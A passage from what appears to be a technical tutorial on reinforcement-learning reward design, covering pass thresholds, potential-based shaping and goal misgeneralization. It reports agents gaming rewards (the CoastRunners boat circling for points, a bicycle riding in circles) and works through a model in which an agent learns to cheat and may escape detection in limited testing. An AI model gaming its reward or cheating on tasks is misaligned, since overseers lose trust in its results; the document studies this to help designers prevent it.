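Under the distributions Russo specifies, with a pass mark of 0.85, the special arm passes 80% of the time and the others about 26%. One round of imitation raises the special arm's share of choices from 1% to 3.1%, compared with 1.8% under the unbiased conversion. At a mark of 0.99, the special arm passes only 1.5% of the time and the others about 7%, so its share falls to 0.2%. The average score starts to fall at a mark of about 0.97.

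Repeated imitation can cause harm at a slightly lower mark of 0.96. The special arm then passes 17.5% of the time, more than the 13% average of the other arms, so the first round helps. But the most volatile arms pass about 21% of the time, and Brun and Sun's result implies that further rounds eventually concentrate on the most volatile arm, which averages only 0.5. A designer who checked the average score after only one round would approve this mark and miss the later drop.

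The unbiased conversion needs scores between 0 and 1, and which score the designer maps to 0 affects how fast the agent learns. If the designer rescaled the scores in the two-option example to run from 0.5 to 1, the options would pass 80% and 65% of the time. One round would then raise the average, on the original scale, from 0.45 to 0.47 instead of 0.50. Mapping the worst possible score to 0 avoids this slowdown. The random passes also add noise, which the designer can reduce by keeping every episode and weighting it by its score.

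Gambling can be useful if the designer will keep only the best result. *Analytical coarse grained potential parameterization by Reinforcement Learning for anisotropic cellulose* (2025) describes an agent that searched for the coefficients of a simplified model of cellulose. With thresholds in the reward, the agent found high-scoring coefficients sooner and more often than without them, though the best scores were similar. Its average reward was lower with thresholds, but the averages may not be strictly comparable because the two runs used different reward functions.

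### How close counts as reaching a goal

In a reaching task, the score is the agent's distance from the goal, and the pass mark is a tolerance radius ε. The agent earns reward when this distance is within ε.

If the target radius is too small, an untrained agent almost never earns a reward. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets anywhere in its workspace. Random movement reached a target with a 1 cm radius in 0.006% of episodes, or about once in 2 million steps. Agents rewarded only for reaching the target failed to learn the task.

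Weihing and Eivazi contrast this failure with the earlier successes that Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. The two results are compatible because the earlier agents reached their targets by chance much more often. Vasan and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the untrained policy should reach the target at least 10 times in 20,000 steps, and the arm's rate was a thousandth of that. They also found that the time limit before a reset strongly affects how often the agent reaches the target, so a designer who can't enlarge the radius can try changing the time limit.

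If the success radius ε is too large, the agent learns to be imprecise. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends when the agent comes within ε of the goal. The best policy then takes the quickest route to the edge of that circle, and getting closer to the centre earns no extra reward.

The radius also doesn't limit the agent's speed. Vasan and colleagues trained some agents with a reward of 1 for every step inside the target, and these agents had difficulty stopping there. Other agents received −1 per step until they were inside the target and almost stationary. They learned more slowly, but eventually reached the target two to three times as fast and stayed inside it longer.

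The model by Vastola and colleagues, in which an agent chooses one number and earns reward near a target, gives a rough idea of the best width. When the agent is a distance d from the target and the effective width is σ, the average pull towards the target is proportional to

(d/σ³) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

The pull toward the target is strongest when the target's width σ is about 58% of the agent's distance d. It is 54 times weaker when σ is a quarter of d, and about 10 times weaker when σ is twice d. A target that is much too narrow is therefore worse than one that is much too wide, and the best width shrinks as the agent gets closer. These ratios would differ for an ordinary tolerance radius, because narrowing the target in this model also raises the reward at its centre.

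### Tightening the radius during training

For years, researchers have shrunk the radius during training. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020), for instance, tightened it continuously for a robot arm. In *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach random targets and always tested it at a radius of 0.02. Agents trained with a random mix of radii from 0.02 to 0.05 were more accurate than those always trained at 0.02, even though they had less practice at the test radius.

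Choosing the radius at which the agent was improving fastest worked better still. This method favoured the larger radii for about the first 150,000 steps and the smaller ones after that. Fournier and colleagues also included the current radius in the network's input. Without it, the same position would give the network the same input whether or not it counted as a success.

More recent evidence also favours gradual tightening, but is less precise. *RobOralScan* (2026) trained a robot to scan teeth, with a pass mark based on how much of the teeth it covered. When the final mark applied from the start, the trained robot passed none of its ten test episodes. In nine of them, the scanner strayed too far from the teeth.

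In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), a robot hand that trained at full difficulty from the start improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower performance than one that started with an easier task. The easier task had looser tolerances, smaller movements and weaker gravity, so the experiment doesn't show how much the looser tolerances contributed.

The designer can also keep a strict radius and relabel failed attempts as successes, as Vargas and colleagues did with their robot arm. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this in a square world 18 units wide. Relabelling helped most when agents always trained at the strictest tolerance, 0.05, where the target covers about 1/40,000 of the area.

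A small radius can be uninformative even when no agent is training. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) chose among skills an agent had already learned. They compared each skill's reward function with that of a new task at sampled positions. In a square of side 1, the comparison was largely uninformative with a radius of 0.03 but useful with 0.07. At most 0.3% of uniformly sampled positions would fall within the smaller radius, compared with 1.5% for the larger one.

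These experiments support starting with a loose tolerance, but they do not show how much precision an agent loses if the tolerance stays loose. None of them trained otherwise identical agents at several fixed radii and compared how close the agents finally came to the goal.

### "Solved" scores

Designers also use thresholds to decide when to stop training or whether to report success. This kind of "solved" score gives the agent no reward, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal, but a threshold that ends an episode can change it.

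Weihing and Eivazi's most successful agents earned a reward that rose smoothly as the arm approached the target, so the 1 cm radius only determined which episodes counted as successes. The radius still has a large effect on reported results. A simple baseline that sent the arm straight to joint angles suitable for the target succeeded in 36.9% of episodes with a 1 cm radius and 51.0% with a 2 cm radius, although its behaviour was the same in both cases, with an average final distance of 3.3 cm.

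An episode counted as a success if the arm reached the target at least once without a collision. This rule hid a large difference between two ways of controlling the joints. Agents that set joint angles directly succeeded in 96.5% of episodes, and those that set changes in the angles in 96.4%. But the agents that set angles directly jittered in and out of the target about 22 times per episode and spent only 42 of the 125 steps inside it, while the others hardly ever left the target and spent 99 steps inside it.

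Using a threshold to decide when to stop practising can save training time. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated two-legged robot practised on a series of terrains. By default, it moved on from a terrain once its return reached a threshold, or after 20 attempts. Without the threshold, it made all 20 attempts every time and spent much of its training on terrains it could already handle.

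Stopping at the first good result is risky if scores are noisy. Suppose a designer tests an agent on ten episodes at a time and calls the task solved if at least nine succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 80% passes such a test 38% of the time. Over five such tests during training, it has a 91% chance of passing at least once, even if it never improves.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) counts how often simulated robots fall before they succeed. It uses a stricter criterion for success, which requires the average of recent rewards to cross the threshold and stay above it. The paper calculates this average from the original task reward, because the training method changes the reward the agent learns from. It reports results at seven thresholds for each robot so the comparison doesn't depend on one arbitrary number. Runs that never reach a threshold are counted as unsolved instead of being left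 out.

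## Adding intermediate rewards

A designer can reward progress towards a pass mark instead of lowering it to make early success more common. This practice, known as shaping, is common in tasks where an untrained agent almost never succeeds. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents win so rarely that rewarding only wins teaches them nothing, so designers usually reward the game score, which rises when the agent kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

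### How a bonus for progress creates a loop

Suppose an agent in a gridworld earns +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. The step into the goal earns the usual +1 plus an extra reward G, and ends the episode.

An agent beside the goal can enter it for 1 + G. It can also step away for 0, step back for +1, and repeat this for ever. Pacing back and forth has a return of

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

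At γ = 0.95, pacing is worth 9.74, so it beats entering the goal when G is below 8.74. At γ = 0.99, pacing is worth 49.75, and the threshold rises to 48.75. With a goal reward of 10, the bonus would therefore make pacing better than entering the goal at γ = 0.99, but not at γ = 0.95.

Without discounting, no goal reward is large enough to stop the agent from collecting extra bonuses first. If episodes last at most 40 steps and the agent can see the time, its best policy is to pace for 38 steps, collect 19 extra bonuses, and then enter the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same effect in reward rules that language models write.

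Giving each bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10 and is eight steps away, and the designer adds a one-time bonus for a checkpoint that adds four steps to the route. At γ = 0.95, the detour lowers the discounted goal reward from 6.98 to 5.69. If the agent reaches the checkpoint on its fourth step, any bonus above about 1.51 makes the detour the better route.

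In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a bonus for progress with no penalty for moving away. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the only opening in a barrier, which was a wall in one task and deadly lava in the other. It saw only a small area around itself and learned by PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Reaching the goal earned at most 1. Moving back and forth between two cells, which took six actions including turns, could earn up to about 2.0 at γ = 0.99. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task. All ten agents trained without it learned the wall task when they had the same field of view.

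### The potential-based theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to success. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives its usual reward plus

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The proof adds up these bonuses over an episode. If the agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted total is

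[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later state except the last. After T steps, the total is

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an episode that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. The agent cannot influence −φ(s₀), since it depends only on where the episode starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

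In the pacing example, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. It is 0 at the goal, −1 beside it and −2 one cell further away. At γ = 0.95 the two kinds of bonus compare as follows:

| Step | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| From beside the goal into it | 1 | 0.95 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| From beside the goal to one cell further away | 0 | 0.95 × (−2) + 1 = −0.90 |
| Back to the cell beside the goal | 1 | 0.95 × (−1) + 2 = 1.05 |

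Stepping away and back earns −0.90 + 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.0975. But it also delays the bonus of 1 for entering the goal by two steps, which reduces its value by 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The agent therefore gains nothing from the loop. Pacing forever earns a total of 1 in shaping rewards, the same as entering the goal at once, so any positive G makes entering the better choice, at any discount factor below 1.

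Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes misstate this result as a claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn a positive reward, as the step back does here, and so can a whole lap. The theorem establishes only that looping cannot raise the agent's total return relative to what it would earn without shaping.

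The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out. A designer might give +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for a step away, which equals the potential-based bonus plus (1 − γ)φ(s′). At γ = 0.95, the extra term is a penalty of 0.05 per step for each cell of distance from the goal. The +1/−1 reward removes the loop that earned extra reward, but it slightly favours routes that approach the goal early over equally short routes that first lead away from it.

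Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the world. In a small gridworld, the designer often does. The simple bonus was safe at γ = 0.95 with a goal reward of 10, and value iteration would have confirmed it. Bahrpeyma also describes newer methods that give the same protection under other conditions. One lets the designer add almost any bonus in an episodic task, as long as the agent has lost all of it again by the end of the episode.

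### The bicycle, the boat and the block

Loops of this kind were a practical problem before the theorem. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it gained reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. A potential based on distance to the goal would have penalised the agent for riding away.

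The boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The agent learned to loop because the targets gave points and kept reappearing.

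Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That fairly describes why the game's makers might have put targets along the route, but the points were also the agent's main source of reward. If OpenAI had turned them into a potential-based bonus, the agent would have gained nothing from either circling or racing, so OpenAI would still have needed a separate reward for finishing.

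*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it. The cause was the reward term for the height of the block's bottom face, not a loop. If the designers had used the height only as a potential, alongside a reward for a correctly stacked block, flipping would have earned nothing over a whole episode.

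### Shaping preserves a wrong reward too

By the theorem, the bonus leaves the optimal policy of the original reward rule unchanged, whether or not that rule matches the intended task. For instance, in Jueng's grid with a pit reward of +20, the return from the start was 16.86 for walking to the pit and 6.38 for walking to the goal. Using minus the distance to the goal as the potential adds 8 to both returns, giving 24.86 and 14.38. The pit is still better by 10.48, even though the bonus appears to guide the agent towards the goal. Osei's cleaning robot likewise kept covering dirt despite its shaping bonus.

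A designer who adds a potential-based bonus should check the original reward rule first, because no potential, even one that perfectly describes the intended task, can correct a mistake in that rule.

The potential can be wrong without changing which policy is optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses an AI model that interprets images to supply the potential. A mistaken potential can still misdirect the agent while it learns.

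### Where an episode stops

The cancellation leaves γᵀφ(s_T), which the agent can influence if episodes can end in states with different potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the final state with the lower original reward becomes the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

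An earlier proposal omitted the bonus from the last step. Grześ shows that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials. He instead treats the potential as zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if a step limit stopped it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

The right potential at a step limit depends on how the learning algorithm treats the limit. If running out of time ends the task, the potential must be zero. In the pacing example with a limit of 40 steps, keeping the usual potential would add a penalty of about 0.13 for each cell between the agent and the goal when time ran out. But if the algorithm treats the limit as truncation and adds the estimated value of the next state, the usual potential is correct, because shaping lowers the true value of that state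 by φ(s_T), which cancels the term left over from the sum. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps, where at γ = 0.99 the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

Setting the potential to zero when an episode ends can also mislead an agent while it learns. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) did this at every ending, including the step limit, in a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step. Their potentials were large and negative, so an episode that timed out ended with a large positive bonus. Some Q-learning agents found the goal quickly, but others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out, and did not learn the task within the training budget. The Q-table did not include the time step, so an agent could not tell that the bonus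 came from the time limit rather than the cell.

Real endings can have the same effect. In Jueng's grid, an agent that follows a shortest route to a pit falls in from a cell five steps from the goal. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the fall earns −10 + 5 = −5, half the original penalty on that step. The bonuses still add up correctly over the whole episode, but the agent has to learn this from their sum.

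Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the consequence in their lava task. Halfway to the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance gave about +0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the wider view died in 53% of episodes with this potential, compared with 23% without shaping. The optimal policy avoided lava in both cases. Those early deaths would still matter for a real robot that can break during training, even if its final policy were perfect.

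### Why shaping can fail to speed up learning

If the potential equals the optimal value of each state, the shaped reward is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, at least when the outcome of each action is certain. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead. Knowing these values would make training unnecessary, but a designer who doesn't know them could try to estimate them.

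Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. Every step cost 1, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used minus the result as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before reaching the goal. The potential was

φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed for the whole task. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state records which flags the agent has, so it cannot collect the same increase again.

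Learning can fail even with a perfect potential if the agent's initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning agents the optimal values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at zero learned fast, and those that started at 0.01 converged even sooner. Agents that started at −1 or +1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why the starting values matter so much. For Q-learning with a table, adding the bonus has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and adding φ(s) to each state's starting entries. With a perfect potential, a table that starts at zero therefore behaves like one that starts at the optimal values. Starting at +1 makes every action look too good, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. Starting at −1 makes every action look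 too bad, so the first one the agent tries soon looks better than the rest, even if it is a poor choice. For a small tabular agent, the designer can use the simpler method of adding the potential to the starting table and leaving out the bonus.

Since a network has no table to fill in, the designer can adjust the potential instead. Müller and Kudenko derived a constant to add to every potential except those at the end of an episode, so that the bonuses suit the starting values and the ordinary reward per step. In a gridworld with a reward only at the goal, they tried three starting values and several constants. For each starting value, only the constant derived for it led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

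Adding a constant to the potentials does not change the optimal policy, but it changes when the agent receives its reward. At γ = 0.99, lowering every potential by 100 adds 1 to each ordinary step and 100 to the last one. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, this adjustment cancelled the step penalty and gave the best results. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, lowering the potentials reduced performance to almost nothing, probably because the large final bonus comes when the pole falls.

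Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials under otherwise identical conditions. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other the length of the shortest route round the obstacles. The agents saw an area of either seven by seven or five by five cells. These are their average success rates over the whole of training, with ten runs in each condition:

| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-route potential |
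|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 56% | 45% | 84% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 44% | 45% | 79% |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 94% | 82% | 65% |

The shortest-route potential helped in the lava task because the agents' main difficulty there was finding the opening. Among agents trained with the wider view and no shaping, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the lava. The straight-line potential, which pointed towards the goal even when lava was in the way, brought no clear benefit. Agents with the wider view already learned the wall task well without shaping, so there was little to improve.

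With the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning in the wall task (p = 0.002). The lower average for the shortest-route potential could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but only seven of the ten agents learned the task well. The other three never learned it and went round in loops until time ran out, whereas all ten agents without shaping learned it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that some agents failed because negative potentials give a small positive bonus for standing still. Without discounting, the failed agents' loops earned more in total than reaching the goal, although reaching the goal still had the higher discounted return. Raising the potentials turned the bonus into a penalty, but two of ten new agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown. They suggest that an agent with a narrow view may struggle to estimate values that now depend on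 its position in the whole grid, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards in their training software may have contributed.

The shortest-route potential also requires a map, and in a grid this small, a designer with a map could calculate the best route directly.

Designers can improve the potential during training if they don't have a good one at the start. The theorem still holds if the bonus uses the first state's potential as it was when the agent left and the next state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma warns that this can go wrong when an algorithm learns from stored experience. If the designer recalculates the arrival potential with a newer version but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the same version restores the potential-based form, but the agent's rewards then change with each update to the potential,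 and the theorem does not guarantee that learning will settle.

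## Choosing the situations the agent trains in and the behaviour it starts from

An agent learns from a reward rule only in the situations that arise during training. Even if the rule is correct everywhere, another goal may earn exactly the same reward in all of those situations. The rewards then don't favour either goal, and the agent may pursue the wrong one when the situation changes. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from specification gaming, in which the rule is at fault. The agent also does well throughout its training, unlike the agents that got stuck in Jueng's pits.

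### One reward rule, two goals

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and chooses once whether to go left or right. A coin lies at one end, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every episode.

The agent's preference for right over left is u + vc. The weight u is a fixed habit of going right, and v is the weight on an input c that shows where the coin is. This input is +s when the coin is on the right and −s when it is on the left, so s measures how prominent the coin is. The probability of going right is

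1 / (1 + e^−(u + vc))

REINFORCE changes each weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at zero, v is therefore always s times u. Training each agent until its total preference reaches 5 gives these results:

| Prominence of the coin, s | Learned u and v | Goes right, coin on the right | Goes right, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 2 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 99.3% | 50% |
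| 2 | 1 and 2 | 99.3% | 4.7% |

All three agents do equally well in training. When the coin moves, the first walks away from it, the second chooses at random and the third goes to it. More training on the same levels would only make the first agent more likely to walk away, because both weights keep growing in the same proportion.

### CoinRun and the mazes

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The networks had many more than a few hundred units and learned by PPO from the pixels of simple video games.

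In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin against the wall at the far right. When the coin was then placed at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

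This is hard to see from the agent's success rate. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that only moved and jumped to the right scored just 3.63 percentage points lower. Most of the agent's successes could therefore have been accidents, and the small difference may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

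To test whether the agent had learned to head for the end wall or simply to go right, Langosco and colleagues let it walk through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The critic, the part of the network that estimates values during training, had learned a different wrong goal from the same rewards. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them.

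In one maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards gave no evidence of whether the colour or the shape mattered, so this choice is not clearly a mistake.

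A third game shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much less frequent, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

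### Following the wrong partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a case that nobody designed. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the partner and remember the route for when it disappeared.

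In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, which were enough to notice the mistake, but it had never needed to use them to check the partner because the partner in training was always right.

Shah and colleagues also produced the failure in a small gridworld by shortening the training episodes. The agent gained 1 for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. When run for 200 steps, the trained agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes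 of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained in episodes of 200.

Their repetition of CoinRun also supports varied training. Agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary, because a designer would think of moving the coin only after noticing that its fixed position was a problem.

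### How many contrary levels an agent needs

More recent work has tried to prevent the failure without knowing the wrong goal in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) begins by proving why ordinary training can fail to prevent it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels, and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet the stopping condition. For example, if the coin is on the left in 2% of corridor episodes, an agent that always goes right has an average return of 0.98. The theorem shows that training may end with such a policy, but not how likely this is.

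Their remedy uses regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets there. A second program searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 whenever the coin is on the left, so the program would keep presenting that case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a guarantee for policies that can see the whole level. If such a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return on any mix of the available levels is within ε of the best possible.

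Searching for high regret would work better than searching for low returns. An impossible level gives every policy a return of zero, so a program searching for low returns could keep choosing it without teaching the agent anything. The level's regret is also zero, because no policy could do better, so a search for high regret would not favour it.

They tested the idea in three gridworlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. With ordinary training, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal until contrary levels made up about 10% of training. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In one of the two harder worlds, every regret-based method produced agents that generalised correctly with only 1% contrary levels.

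The most successful method edited levels to create similar ones and calculated each level's best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it instead used the agent's highest return so far as an estimate of the best return, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests, where an agent rarely gets a high return by chance on the levels that matter. A designer of a small gridworld can avoid this problem by calculating the best return with value iteration.

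The method can't present a situation that the designer's level generator never produces. When there were no contrary levels to begin with, the method helped only if the edits could create some. It also needs the reward rule to be correct in rare situations, where the designer is least likely to have checked it.

### Goals left over from earlier training

The goal an agent learns depends on its starting behaviour as well as its training levels. Suppose the corridor agent with the faint coin input, s = 0.5, has already learned to follow coins and starts with u = 0 and v = 6. Training it until its total preference reaches 5 gives u = 1.6 and v = 6.8. When the coin moves to the left, this agent goes to it 86% of the time. An agent that started with zero weights and had the same rewards, levels and final training score went to the coin less than 5% of the time.

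Brown and Young (2026) studied such leftovers systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes, earning 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape and losing 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in turn, for 3 million steps per object. The main comparison covered 108 agents. To measure each agent's learned preferences, Brown and Young placed it in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

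The preferences were surprisingly orderly, given that most of these choices never arose in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and for 89.73% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the yellow-gem agent had favoured colour, so a designer can't assume that networks will always rely on the same kind of feature.

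Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce quite different preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences in new situations from its training history.

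### Why a common action can beat a better one

A model with only three actions shows how the starting policy can have such a strong effect. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analysed it in 2026. The agent chooses once per episode between failing at a task, doing it honestly and cheating. As in the earlier softmax example, each action has a preference number. On average, a REINFORCE update changes an action's preference in proportion to

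π(r − average reward)

where π is the action's current probability and r is its reward. The factor π appears because the agent learns about an action mostly by trying it, and it tries common actions more often.

Failing earns 0. Honest work earns 0.8 on average, because the agent can do only 80% of the tasks, and cheating always earns 1. Suppose the agent starts by failing 90% of the time, working honestly 9% of the time and cheating 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.082, and the first update, with a step size of 1, is:

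| Action | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.90 | −0.082 | −0.0738 |
| Work honestly | 0.09 | 0.718 | +0.0646 |
| Cheat | 0.01 | 0.918 | +0.0092 |

The update strengthens honest work seven times as much as cheating, even though cheating earns more. But the average reward rises as the agent improves. Once it passes 0.8, honest work earns less than average and its preference starts to fall, while cheating continues to gain. Following the average update gives approximately these probabilities:

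| Updates | Fail | Work honestly | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 9 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,800 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | below 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

A designer who tested the agent 100 times after 400 updates would have a 73% chance of seeing no cheating. But cheating is the optimal policy under this rule, and the agent eventually learns it. If the agent started with a 0.1% chance of cheating instead of 1%, it would still learn to cheat, but would take more than 100 times as long.

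These figures describe the average update, but a real agent learns from a limited number of sampled attempts. Geodesic also simulated this sampling and found that chance mattered a lot early on. Some runs sampled the cheating action in the first few updates and went on to learn it, even from starting policies that looked safe on average. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the variation.

The early advantage of honest work also depends on the learning rule. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how sensitive the probabilities are to each preference, removes the factor π. Each preference then grows in proportion to its reward. Cheating would gain on honest work from the first update and, with the same starting policy, catch up after about 11 units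 of training.

### When two actions earn the same reward

If two actions earn the same reward, the rule gives no reason to prefer either, and the starting policy decides between them. Suppose A and B both earn r, the highest available reward, and A starts out more likely. With softmax, the logarithm of π_A/π_B equals the difference between the two preferences. Subtracting B's update from A's shows that this difference changes at a rate of

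(π_A − π_B)(r − average reward)

The first factor is positive because A is more likely than B. The second is positive as long as some worse action still has any probability, because that keeps the average below r. The difference therefore grows, so B cannot catch up, and A keeps gaining on B for as long as training continues.

The effect can be large. Suppose the agent starts by failing 90% of the time, choosing A 6% of the time and B 4%. By the time failures are down to 1%, it chooses A about 91% of the time and B about 8%. The ratio of A to B has risen from 1.5 to about 12, although the designer's rule never favoured A.

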